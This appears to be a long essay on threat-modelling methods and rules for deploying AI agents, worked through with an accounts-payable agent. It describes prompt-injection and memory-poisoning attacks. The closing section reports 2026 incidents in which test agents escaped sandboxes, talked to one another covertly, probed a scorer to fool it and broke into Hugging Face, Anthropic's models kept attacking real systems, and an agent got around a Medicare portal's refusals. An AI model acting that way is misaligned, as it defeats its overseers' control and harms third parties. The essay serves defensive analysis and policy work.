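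*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) tests threat-modelling tools on deliberately vulnerable applications and checks the results against the known flaws, which is a better check than an expert's opinion alone. It uses this approach to compare ThreMoLIA, an AI-assisted method, with Microsoft's threat-modelling tool. The applications may also have flaws that nobody planted, so the list of known flaws may be incomplete.

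It is probably safer to use an AI-written draft to add threats than to dismiss them. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), language models generally gave lower risk ratings than human experts. The gap was smaller for external threats, such as those from third parties. If the accounts team let a model decide which threats to ignore, the model might drop some that an expert would have kept.

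### Where agents fit STRIDE badly

An agent can do harm without an attacker. Suppose a vendor sends a credit note for $3,000, meaning the vendor owes the company that amount. The agent mistakes it for an invoice and pays $3,000, so the vendor now owes $6,000. Kohnfelder and Garg's original definition of a threat includes accidents like this, but a team could work through all six STRIDE categories without thinking of it, because nobody has posed as anyone, altered any data or gained any privilege.

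Methods designed for AI may also be weak at finding socio-technical threats, which arise from how people and software work together. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, practitioners at a small firm rated three threat-modelling methods and gave the lowest ratings across the methods to support for finding these threats.

An agent's behaviour also varies between runs. A data-flow diagram shows that the agent can request a payment, but not how often it will request a wrong one. If a malicious email succeeds on 10% of attempts, a team that tries it three times has a 73% chance of never seeing it succeed, and could then dismiss the threat. The team would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

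Trust boundaries can move while an agent runs. The diagram of the accounts-payable agent has a boundary between the vendor and the agent, but once the agent reads an email, the vendor's text is inside that boundary. A note in memory can carry the text into another job weeks later. An agent that connects to new tools as it works may also deal with outside parties that aren't on the diagram. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) criticise STRIDE for treating a system's architecture as static, and similarly criticise PASTA, a method organised around an attacker's behaviour. A team can reduce the problem by drawing the system in its worst state, just after the agent has read a hostile email.

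Finally, an agent can do harm through a chain of steps that are each permitted. The accounts-payable agent may look up one vendor's prices, save them in a note about a dispute, and later copy the note into the reference line of a payment to a competitor. The STRIDE analysis listed the risk that the agent reveals confidential prices, but not this route. Such a route is easy to miss when analysts examine elements one at a time. STRIDE per interaction takes a wider view but still covers only one link at a time, and it didn't improve the students' recall.

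### New and redefined categories

The seventh category in *ASTRIDE* covers attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, false information in the agent's memory or context, unsafe use of tools, and interference with the model's reasoning. A team could add this category to its checklist by hand. *ASTRIDE* also automates the analysis. Several vision-language models, which take images as well as text, each read the system's diagram and list possible threats. Another language model compares the lists and combines them into one threat model.

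The vision models trained on part of a set of about 1,200 diagrams labelled with the correct threats. Software had generated the diagrams, so the labels were largely synthetic. Before this training, one model found only prompt injection in a sample diagram. Afterwards it also found poisoned context and an unsafe tool call. The paper claims a significant gain in accuracy, but it supports this with examples and training curves, and reports neither precision nor recall. The results therefore can't rule out that the trained models were also reporting more false threats. The error on diagrams held back from training was up to three times the error on the training diagrams, which suggests that the model had partly memorised its examples.

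Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz keep six categories in their STRIDE-AI framework but change what they mean:

| STRIDE category | Meaning in STRIDE-AI |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Imitating a trusted model to collect users' prompts |
| Tampering | Poisoning a model or its training data |
| Repudiation | Losing the records that link an output to its source |
| Information disclosure | Recovering training data by repeatedly querying the model |
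| Denial of service | Making the model use excessive computing power |
| Elevation of privilege | Getting the model to ignore its safety training |

These definitions suit a company that trains or hosts a model. For the accounts team, they work better as additions to the ordinary definitions than as replacements. If the team used only the new ones, it could overlook a criminal who poses as a vendor or uses the clerk's login. It might also miss the central threat to this agent, since the model can pay a false invoice without breaking any safety rule.

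In the chatbot test described earlier, where safeguards cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to 15%, two reviewers independently judged whether each of 150 attempts had worked and settled disagreements by discussion. (The rates must be rounded, because 15% of 150 is 22.5.) The test measured whether two safeguards stopped a chosen set of attacks, but didn't compare the threats teams find with and without the new categories.

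The framework's scores are also less precise than they look. The likelihood scale rates how much skill and equipment an attack requires. Yet Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz lowered the likelihood from 4 to 2 after adding the safeguards, even though a malicious email was still as easy to send. They acknowledge that scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement and that analysts might disagree.

### Layers and threat lists

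MAESTRO, which Zambare and colleagues use, divides an agent into seven layers: the foundation model, data operations, the agent framework that plans and calls tools, infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of people and other agents. A team assigns each threat to the layer where it mainly arises, then notes which other layers it could affect.

STRIDE covers only the parts in the diagram, and the accounts-payable agent's diagram left out the company that supplies the model. Every invoice the agent reads may pass through that supplier's computers, and a change to the model could alter how the agent reads invoices. A team that considers the foundation-model layer is likely to notice the omission.

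Zambare and colleagues built a network-monitoring agent and listed ten threats to it. They scored each threat from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and ease of exploitation, and multiplied the three numbers. Overloading the agent with data got the maximum score of 27. To test this threat, they replayed a recorded denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets per second, and the agent's status updates slowed. One passage describes a roughly thirteenfold increase in the interval between updates, but another seems to describe a rise from 5 or 6 seconds to 13, so the size of the slowdown is unclear. They also tested memory poisoning by altering the agent's historical log.

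The experiments confirm that both threats are real, but they're poor evidence that MAESTRO finds more than STRIDE. Overloading an agent is denial of service and altering its log is tampering, so ordinary STRIDE would cover both. The researchers assigned the scores themselves, without an independent answer key. MAESTRO's layers are also as ambiguous as STRIDE's categories. Memory manipulation belongs mainly to the foundation-model layer in one of the paper's tables and to the agent-framework layer in another.

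Threat lists are simpler to use. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of ten major risks for applications that use language models, including prompt injection and giving a model too much power to act. MITRE ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. Neither provides a procedure for assessing a particular system, as Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz point out. A team still has to draw a diagram of the system and work out where each entry applies.

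*LLM in the Middle* (2025) combines a threat list with STRIDE by giving each threat one or more STRIDE categories and, where possible, an OWASP category, then recalculating its severity for the system in question. One such threat, token wasting, in which an attacker makes the model process text at the owner's expense, scored higher in a scenario where the attacker needed no special access. The accounts-payable agent is similarly exposed, because anyone who knows its email address can send it a long document. A list can remind the team of this threat, but the team has no complete reference to check the list against, and the newest attacks are the most likely to be missing.

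### Starting from the loss with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it to study accidents in complex systems such as aircraft, which can fail even when every part works as designed. A team using STPA follows four steps, starting with the outcomes it wants to avoid and working back to the decisions that could cause them.

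**The analyst names the losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome the company can't accept, such as losing money or having a vendor stop deliveries. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss. Here, one hazard is a payment on its way to an account nobody has confirmed, and another is a genuine bill still unpaid after its due date.

The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information comes back. Employees maintain the verified vendor list, which the company added after the STRIDE analysis. The agent requests payments, and the payment service checks them and instructs the bank. Feedback includes the bank's confirmation, the status of each entry on the vendor list, and complaints from unpaid vendors. Each controller also has a picture of the current situation, which may be wrong.

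**Find the unsafe control actions.** STPA has four kinds. The table applies them to the action "pay the invoice".

| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not acting when action is needed | A genuine bill stays unpaid because nobody has finished checking the vendor's new account |
| Acting when this creates a hazard | The payment service pays an account that doesn't belong to the vendor |
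| Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order | The payment service pays before an employee has confirmed the new account |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | Instalments continue after the vendor has closed the account |

**Explain how each could happen.** These explanations are called causal scenarios. Paying before anyone has verified the bank details could happen in several ways, none of which involves a criminal:

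- A vendor changes banks. On Monday an employee types the new account number into the vendor list, planning to phone the vendor on Tuesday, but gets a digit wrong. The payment service treats every account on the list as verified, and pays that night.
- Two employees must approve each change to the list. Each assumes that the other has phoned the vendor.
- The vendor threatens to stop deliveries over a late bill, so a manager tells an employee to add the account now and make the call later.

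The STRIDE analysis identified the vendor list as a danger, and the company responded by requiring two approvals. STPA shows that honest employees can make the list ineffective by doing things in the wrong order, and that adding a second approver may make both approvers less careful. A STRIDE team might have thought of this too, but none of the six categories prompts a team to consider timing.

The remedy is also different. The vendor list needs a separate record of the phone call, with the date, the number dialled and the name of the employee who made it. The payment service should reject any account without that record. Failing to pay is also on the list of unsafe actions, so someone should get an alert when a new account has waited more than, say, three days for a call.

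STPA takes effort, and the team needs people who know how the accounts department works in practice, including the shortcuts staff take when they're busy. This agent has few consequential actions, but one with hundreds of tools would need far more analysis. Because the example is invented, there is also no known set of scenarios to check the analysis against. The example can show how the method works, but not how often real teams would find such scenarios or how many they would miss.

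### The methods compared

The effort ratings below are rough judgements, except for the hours measured in the studies of STRIDE.

| Method | What it is best at finding | Effort | Evidence and answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Attacks on each part of a system | Moderate; about 25 person-hours per team in 2015 | Student studies with recall of 31% to 62%, marked against researchers' answer keys |
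| *ASTRIDE* | Attacks specific to agents | Low once someone has trained the models | Training curves and examples, with mostly synthetic labels |
| STRIDE-AI | Attacks on models and their data | Moderate | One chatbot test, judged by two reviewers |
| MAESTRO | Parts missing from the diagram, and threats that spread between layers | Moderate to high | Two attacks on one agent, with no answer key for the list of threats |
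| OWASP and MITRE ATLAS | Known weaknesses and attack techniques | Low | Collected knowledge, with no measure of what is missing |
| STPA | Accidents, bad timing and poor coordination | High for each action | The worked example here, with no answer key |

STRIDE has the best evidence in this table, largely because people have studied it longer. Its low recall is no reason to prefer a method whose recall nobody has measured.

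### Treating the agent as an untrusted insider

A defender of STRIDE could answer that the method needs no new categories if the team treats the agent as an untrusted insider. The team would assume that the agent may take any action its credentials allow, at the worst possible time. It would then make little difference whether the cause of a harmful action was a malicious email, a misread credit note or an unlucky run. The team would set limits outside the model, much as the company did with the daily cap and the verified vendor list.

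This defence covers much of the gap. The moving boundary matters less if the team never trusts the agent, and some chains of permitted steps become easier to break. For example, if the payment service writes the reference line itself, the agent can't use that line to reveal another vendor's prices, however they got into its memory.

People may be worse at identifying insider threats than outsider threats. Most of Tuma and Scandariato's teams correctly identified more outsider threats, and the insider threats they reported were often unrealistic. But an agent should be easier to analyse than a disgruntled employee, because the company can list the agent's tools and permissions.

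Assuming the worst also does not show how often it will happen. An agent that misreads one invoice in 20 and one that misreads one in 10,000 would get the same daily cap, but perhaps only the more accurate one is worth using. The company still needs repeated tests to tell them apart.

The defence is weakest when the agent isn't at fault. In the mistyped account number example, the agent requests a payment for a genuine invoice and the payment service follows its rules. An employee makes the mistake by adding the account before phoning the vendor, so distrusting the agent wouldn't prevent it. A company with limited time could use STRIDE for the whole system, treating the agent as an untrusted insider, and keep STPA for the few actions that are hard to undo, which for this agent are sending money and changing the account that receives it.

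## Whether a completed threat model should be required before deployment

The accounts team can't be certain that it has found every threat to its agent, whether it uses STRIDE or STPA, so it makes no sense for a rule to require that certainty. A rule could still require the team to deal with the threats it did find before the agent pays its first bill. Whether that is worth requiring depends on how much time and money the analysis takes, how quickly it goes out of date, and whether tests or a staged release would work better.

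### Completed and exhaustive threat models

A completed threat model, as defined earlier, has an answer for every threat the team identified, even if the answer is that someone accepts the risk. An exhaustive threat model would identify every threat that exists. A reviewer can check for completeness by reading down the list, but can't check for exhaustiveness, because that would require a full list of threats to compare it with. The researchers who counted the threats that students missed could do so only because they had written an answer key.

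*A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* uses the NotPetya cyberattack to show that an exhaustive threat model is unrealistic. Hackers weaponised malware that originated with a government, and it then hit organisations almost at random. The shipping company Maersk had to halt shipments and Cadbury had to stop making chocolate. A software team at a chocolate factory would be unlikely to predict that sequence of events.

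Only a completed threat model can therefore be a condition of deployment, but this condition would reward teams for listing fewer threats. A team that lists eight threats and answers them all would pass, while a team that lists 44 and leaves two unanswered would fail, although it probably understands its agent far better. To avoid this, the reviewer would also have to ask how the team made its list, for instance whether it considered every element on the diagram and whether an outsider looked for omissions.

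### The case for requiring one

An agent can do damage as soon as it has working credentials, so a company that analyses the accounts-payable agent after launch is exposed until the analysis is finished. The $5,000 limit looked like a reasonable precaution until the STRIDE analysis showed that twenty false invoices could take $100,000 in a day. A company that skipped the analysis would have launched the agent with that weakness.

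Supporters also argue that design changes take the least effort early. For example, having the payment service write the audit log is a small change before launch, but afterwards auditors and other programs may already rely on the agent's version. This argument is plausible for agents, but the general claim that software problems get much harder to fix over time has weaker support than its popularity suggests. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2017), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, examined 171 software projects and found no consistent rise in the effort needed to fix problems later. All of those projects followed the same disciplined development method, so a hastily built agent might be different. The study also didn't measure what attackers took before problems were fixed, which is the larger worry with an agent that moves money.

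A requirement would also force somebody to own the residual risk. If nobody has to sign off, the engineer who connects the agent to the payment service accepts the risk by default, probably without knowing its size. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend risk-ownership policies, and a required signature would set a deadline for them. Voluntary analysis is also among the first things teams drop when a launch is late.

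Some people inside AI companies want similar requirements for the companies themselves. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. The comparison suits a company training a model that could cause a catastrophe, but it suits an accounts department using an agent less well, because a nuclear plant keeps much the same design for decades, while an engineer may change an agent's instructions every week.

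### The case for a short model that expires

If the agent changes every week, a long document describing it will soon be wrong. One alternative is to require a short, dated threat model that expires when the model, tools or data change.

*A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* recommends working "little and often". It warns that teams attempting an exhaustive analysis at the start can run out of time and patience before they find any real threats, and that others spend their whole budget on documents and never make the fixes. It suggests starting with 90-minute sessions that cover only what the team is working on. Each session is split about equally between drawing the system, listing threats and choosing fixes. The most effective session it describes took less than 15 minutes.

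For the accounts-payable agent, one such session might cover the proposed tool for changing vendors' bank details. If the team asked who could cause the agent to use it, they could notice within minutes the danger that the risk formula understated.

The agencies describe a fault in which software checks an agent's permissions only at startup, so an attacker can exploit an old approval that should no longer apply. A company that examines an agent only at launch makes the same mistake on a longer timescale, because its threat model can go out of date.

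Short sessions can miss threats that cross several parts of the system. The hidden-text attack passed from an email into the agent's memory and then into a payment, and a team that examined these parts in different months might never have connected them, so someone needs to look at the whole diagram at least once. The guide's advice also comes from its writer's experience with ordinary software teams in 2020, not from a comparison of short and long sessions.

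### The case for relying on tests, staged release or a safety case

Opponents of a requirement object that any analysis before launch is a prediction, and that agents are unusually hard to predict. The agencies themselves write that emergent and unpredictable behaviour makes it "difficult to assess security risks fully before deployment". OpenAI had this problem with its framework for dangerous capabilities. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company called the original version, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. The framework depended on similar forecasts about what could go wrong, although it wasn't a threat model of a particular agent.

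If a threat model is compulsory, companies may also treat it as a formality. A consultant could fill in all 44 rows for the accounts-payable agent from a template, and the company could reuse the document the next year with only the date changed. Green's objection to human oversight also applies, since a signed threat model could make a badly designed agent look acceptable.

The alternatives put more weight on what an agent or model does. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a proposal that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published in July 2026. A new standards body would test the most capable models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United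 States. Amodei prefers a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. Both plans concern models, so neither would determine which payments a company's own agent should be able to make.

Another alternative is to require a safety case, the kind of structured argument on which Feng and colleagues modelled their autonomy case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have used such cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable systems use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper does not cover companies that only build products on those systems, but the method could work for them too.

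A threat model starts with what could go wrong, while a safety case starts with a claim and has to support it. For the accounts-payable agent, the claim might be that no attack through the agent can cost the company more than $20,000 without the clerk's approval. Three pieces of evidence would support it:

- In a test, the payment service made four of twenty $5,000 payments and held the rest.
- Access records show that the agent can't change the daily cap, and that changing it takes two employees.
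- Someone reconciles the account every evening, and can stop further payments before the next day's allowance becomes available.

This is more persuasive than a list of safeguards because each item can turn out to be false. But the company could choose the evidence only after it knew how the claim could fail. It would not have thought to check who can change the cap unless someone had listed that as a threat.

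The other alternatives also depend on a threat model. Testers need one to help them choose scenarios, and the agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". A staged release needs limits for its first stage, and the company needs some basis for setting them. The objections are good reasons not to accept a threat model as sufficient evidence of safety, but they are much weaker reasons to do without one.

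### Medical devices, cars and connected products

Legislators have mostly required a risk assessment for other products that attackers can reach over a network, and have left the choice of method to standards, guidance or the manufacturer.

Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. A manufacturer seeking permission to sell one must submit plans for handling vulnerabilities, have processes that provide a "reasonable assurance" of security, and list the device's software components. The section doesn't explicitly require a threat model. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews the applications, treats threat modelling and cybersecurity risk assessment as separate activities within security risk management. The guidance isn't binding. In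 it, "should" means recommended, and a manufacturer can use another approach if it satisfies the law. The law firm Hogan Lovells likewise says that the statute requires the assurance, while the FDA recommends the documents that demonstrate it.

The recommendation probably has more force in practice than in law. A manufacturer that leaves out the threat model must convince the FDA's reviewers in some other way, and a delay could cost it far more than preparing the threat model would.

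Car regulation comes closer to requiring a completed threat model. UN Regulation 155, which the European Union has applied to new vehicles since July 2024, requires an approval authority to examine both the manufacturer's system for managing cybersecurity and each type of vehicle. For each type, the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" and manage the risks it identifies. A truly exhaustive assessment seems impossible, but the regulation lists threats in an annex, so an authority can confirm that the manufacturer considered each of those. It can't confirm that the manufacturer considered every other relevant risk.

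The regulation doesn't prescribe a method, but many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard. Its procedure for threat analysis and risk assessment is effectively threat modelling. The manufacturer identifies what needs protection, describes how someone could damage it, works out the possible attack paths and rates how feasible they are. It then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain each risk.

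The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, is due to apply in full from December 2027. A manufacturer will have to assess a product's cybersecurity risks, document the assessment and update it while the product is supported. The act doesn't require a particular form of threat modelling. It covers products that a company places on the market, so it generally wouldn't apply to an agent that a company built for its own accounts department.

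| Rules | What the law requires | Place of threat modelling | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Reasonable assurance of security, with supporting plans and a component list | Recommended in FDA guidance | The FDA, before sale |
| UN Regulation 155 | A risk assessment that considers listed threats, and management of the risks found | Part of a voluntary standard | The approval authority, before sale |
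| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A documented risk assessment, kept up to date | The manufacturer's choice | Usually nobody before sale, but authorities can order a product off the market |

These precedents support requiring an analysis more than they support requiring STRIDE or any other named method. All three place the main duty on the manufacturer, which leaves a gap for agents. The accounts team itself made some of the riskiest decisions about its agent, including which tools to connect and how much to let it spend.

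### Effects and costs

There is little direct evidence that requiring threat models makes systems safer. One of the few studies in a working organisation is *The Battle for New York* (2018), in which Stevens, Votipka and colleagues introduced threat modelling to the office that defends New York City's computer systems. Thirty days after training, 20 of the 25 participants were regularly using it in their work. After 120 days, safeguards designed by participants had blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and dealt with three vulnerabilities in public-facing servers.

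These are real benefits, but the study had no comparison group, and a good security audit might have led to some of the same safeguards. The participants also had experienced researchers to help them and no regulator to satisfy. People who are required to complete a threat model may put less thought into it.

The cost is easier to estimate. The student teams described earlier needed about 25 person-hours each, so even at $100 an hour, a similar effort for the accounts-payable agent would cost $2,500. That is half the value of one false invoice at the limit. The cost becomes a serious objection when a company has many agents and must repeat the work. If a company ran 200 agents, changed each one monthly and repeated the full effort after every change, the work would take about 60,000 hours a year, or 30 full-time employees working 2,000 hours each.

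| Requirement | Hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| A 25-hour analysis after every change | 60,000 | 30 |
| A 90-minute session for four people after every change | 14,400 | About 7 |
| The same session, but only for the 20 agents that can do the most damage | 1,440 | Less than 1 |

The first version would probably fail because staff would find ways around it. The last version is feasible, and how much work it takes depends mostly on how well the company chooses the 20 agents.

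A completed threat model commits a company to safeguards, which often take more work than writing the document. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security for OpenAI's research environments took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to research. Many training and evaluation jobs remained paused until the company could upgrade the systems they ran on. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements, which include safety cases, slow the release of models. Few companies face costs like these, but supporters of a rule requiring threat models should count the costs of safeguards as well as paperwork.

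### What is asked for AI agents and models now

The six cyber agencies come close to asking for a threat model before deployment, but their wording is inconsistent. In the main text, they write that threat modelling during planning "can enhance awareness" and recommend using up-to-date threat lists such as OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS. They also include threat modelling in an appendix headed "Cyber security prerequisites before implementation of AI agents", which makes it sound compulsory, but the main text introduces these as prerequisites "to consider". In their conclusion, the agencies describe governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight as "essential prerequisites" but omit threat modelling.

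The agencies admit that nobody can fully assess the risks beforehand, which is compatible with all of this if they want a completed threat model, not an exhaustive one. They also recommend continuing to assess an agent against "evolving threat models" after deployment, which fits the case for a model that expires. But the document is general advice, like Singapore's framework, so companies break no rule by ignoring it.

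The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding but covers far fewer companies. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to society. The code, published in July 2025, gives these developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to identify such risks, work out how each could come about, evaluate the model, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must report the results to the AI Office when it releases the model, and update the report if something undermines its reasoning.

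Working out the pathways to a harm is close to threat modelling, but the system analysed is a model rather than a company's agent. In May 2026, OpenAI published an account of how its practices fit the code and a similar law in California (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models deployed externally, and to internal deployment only where a model might get around oversight. The accounts team could learn from such documents whether its supplier had considered large-scale cyberattacks, but not who can edit the team's own vendor list.

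OpenAI has gone further for training, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Ideally, this would be a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make one as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

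卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review of a safety case would work. The case covers the model's alignment, its containment and the monitoring of its actions. Another member of the team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The people in charge of the training run must respond to the dissent. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

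This is a stronger check than the one in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, under which an advisory group recommended safeguards and the company's leadership could approve or reject them. But everyone with a veto still works for the company. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wants the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too, and worries about the guidelines' reliance on enumerating risks, a worry that also applies to threat models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment.

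### What a workable requirement would check

A company could start by requiring a threat model only for agents that can spend money, change important records, run code on live systems or send information outside the company. An agent that only summarises public documents could have a short note explaining why it is exempt. The FDA similarly scales the documentation it recommends to a device's risk.

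For each agent that needs a threat model, a reviewer would check six things.

| What to check | Example for the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|
| Scope | Everything from the vendor's email to the bank transfer, including the vendor list and the model's supplier |
| Versions | The exact model, instructions, tools and payment limits that the team analysed |
| Owner | The head of accounts, who accepts a possible loss of $20,000 a day |
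| Open threats | False notes about disputes may mislead the agent; until the team fixes this, the clerk approves all bills from vendors in a dispute |
| Expiry | After six months, or earlier if a listed change or an incident occurs |
| Who may refuse | The head of accounts or the head of security, either of whom can refuse alone |

The threat model should cover whatever the agent connects to, just as the FDA's definition of a medical device system includes hospital networks and update servers. A threat model limited to the agent's software would have missed the most useful safeguards in the example, the daily cap and the verified vendor list, because both are outside that software.

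The rule should allow an agent to be deployed with an open threat if the owner accepts the threat in writing, sets a date for the fix and restricts the agent in the meantime. If the rule forbade all open threats, a team that found a difficult problem the day before launch would have a reason not to write it down.

The expiry triggers need to be specific, because almost all software changes constantly. The FDA separates changes that may affect a device's cybersecurity from changes unlikely to do so. For the accounts-payable agent, the first group would include a new model version, tool, source of outside text or payment limit. The second would include correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's emails to vendors. Urgent security updates shouldn't have to wait for a meeting, so the company could install them immediately and review the threat model within a week.

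An expired threat model shouldn't stop payments altogether, or managers would press the reviewer to renew it at once. Invoices could go to the clerk until it is renewed, as with the expiring payment limit suggested earlier.

A refusal also has to have a practical effect. The simplest way to ensure this is to have whoever issues credentials check for a current threat model. An agent without one would not receive access to the live payment service, and access would expire on the same day as the threat model. The engineer who built the agent shouldn't be the person who approves it, and one refusal should be enough to stop deployment.

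None of these checks would reveal a serious threat that the team never thought of. A small company could borrow OpenAI's idea of a written dissent and ask someone from another department to spend two hours looking for threats without seeing the team's list. The overlap between the two lists can then be used to estimate roughly how many threats both missed. Suppose the team found 30 genuine threats and the outsider found 10, of which 8 were already on the team's list. This suggests that the team's 30 threats are about 80% of the total, which would be about 38. The two lists together contain 32, so about six remain unfound. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the two searches were independent and all threats were equally easy to find, whereas a threat that is hard for the team to imagine is likely to be hard for the outsider too.

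## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about thresholds and threat models

Real incidents can also reveal threats missing from a team's list. In 2026, AI companies and the Australian government disclosed several cases in which agents did things nobody had authorised. Four of these cases can serve as tests of threat modelling and the three kinds of threshold. Three happened while a developer was testing its own models, and one in ordinary use.

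### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and instructions to exploit only that flaw. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses on released models. Each agent was supposed to work alone.

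The boundary failed at an internal service that supplied the agents with software packages. Many sandboxes could reach this service, and the service could reach the internet. Agents used it to leave one another messages and to get online by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Once online, they found working passwords and keys for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

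OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

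The incident seems to have started with impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Either way, the attack gained the agents nothing, because they were trying to get past a check for cheating that OpenAI's scorer didn't include.

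OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The information didn't reach the leaders who handled the July outage, or they didn't see its importance |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert led staff to agents using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
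| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity in the package service | OpenAI stopped the test, and the next day connected it to the break-in |

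The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, a day after testing resumed. They also attacked OpenAI itself, and by 19 July had gained administrator access to a group of computers in its research systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced its involvement in the Hugging Face break-in, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

### Anthropic's models in misconfigured tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, in one case as early as April.

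Anthropic had told the models to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but put no limits on where the models could look. The machines, which belonged to a testing partner called Irregular, were actually online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the models could reach the internet without escaping from anything.

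Three models were involved, and they behaved differently when signs appeared that a target was real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. Its reasoning included the point that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that everything was simulated.
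- An unreleased test model broke into one company's application and stopped when its reasoning identified the target as real.

The newest model behaved best, which is mildly encouraging, but Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. At first the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both weak operational security and the models' behaviour, specifically motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The later explanation is more convincing, because a false statement about internet access can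 explain why Opus 4.7 started its attack but does not explain well why the model continued after identifying the target as real.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June, during another of OpenAI's internal evaluations, an agent was looking up information on the web about public spending on medicine. It tried to get figures from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the refusals and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports OpenAI's statement that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it opened patient records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* adds that the agent wrote files to an internal server.

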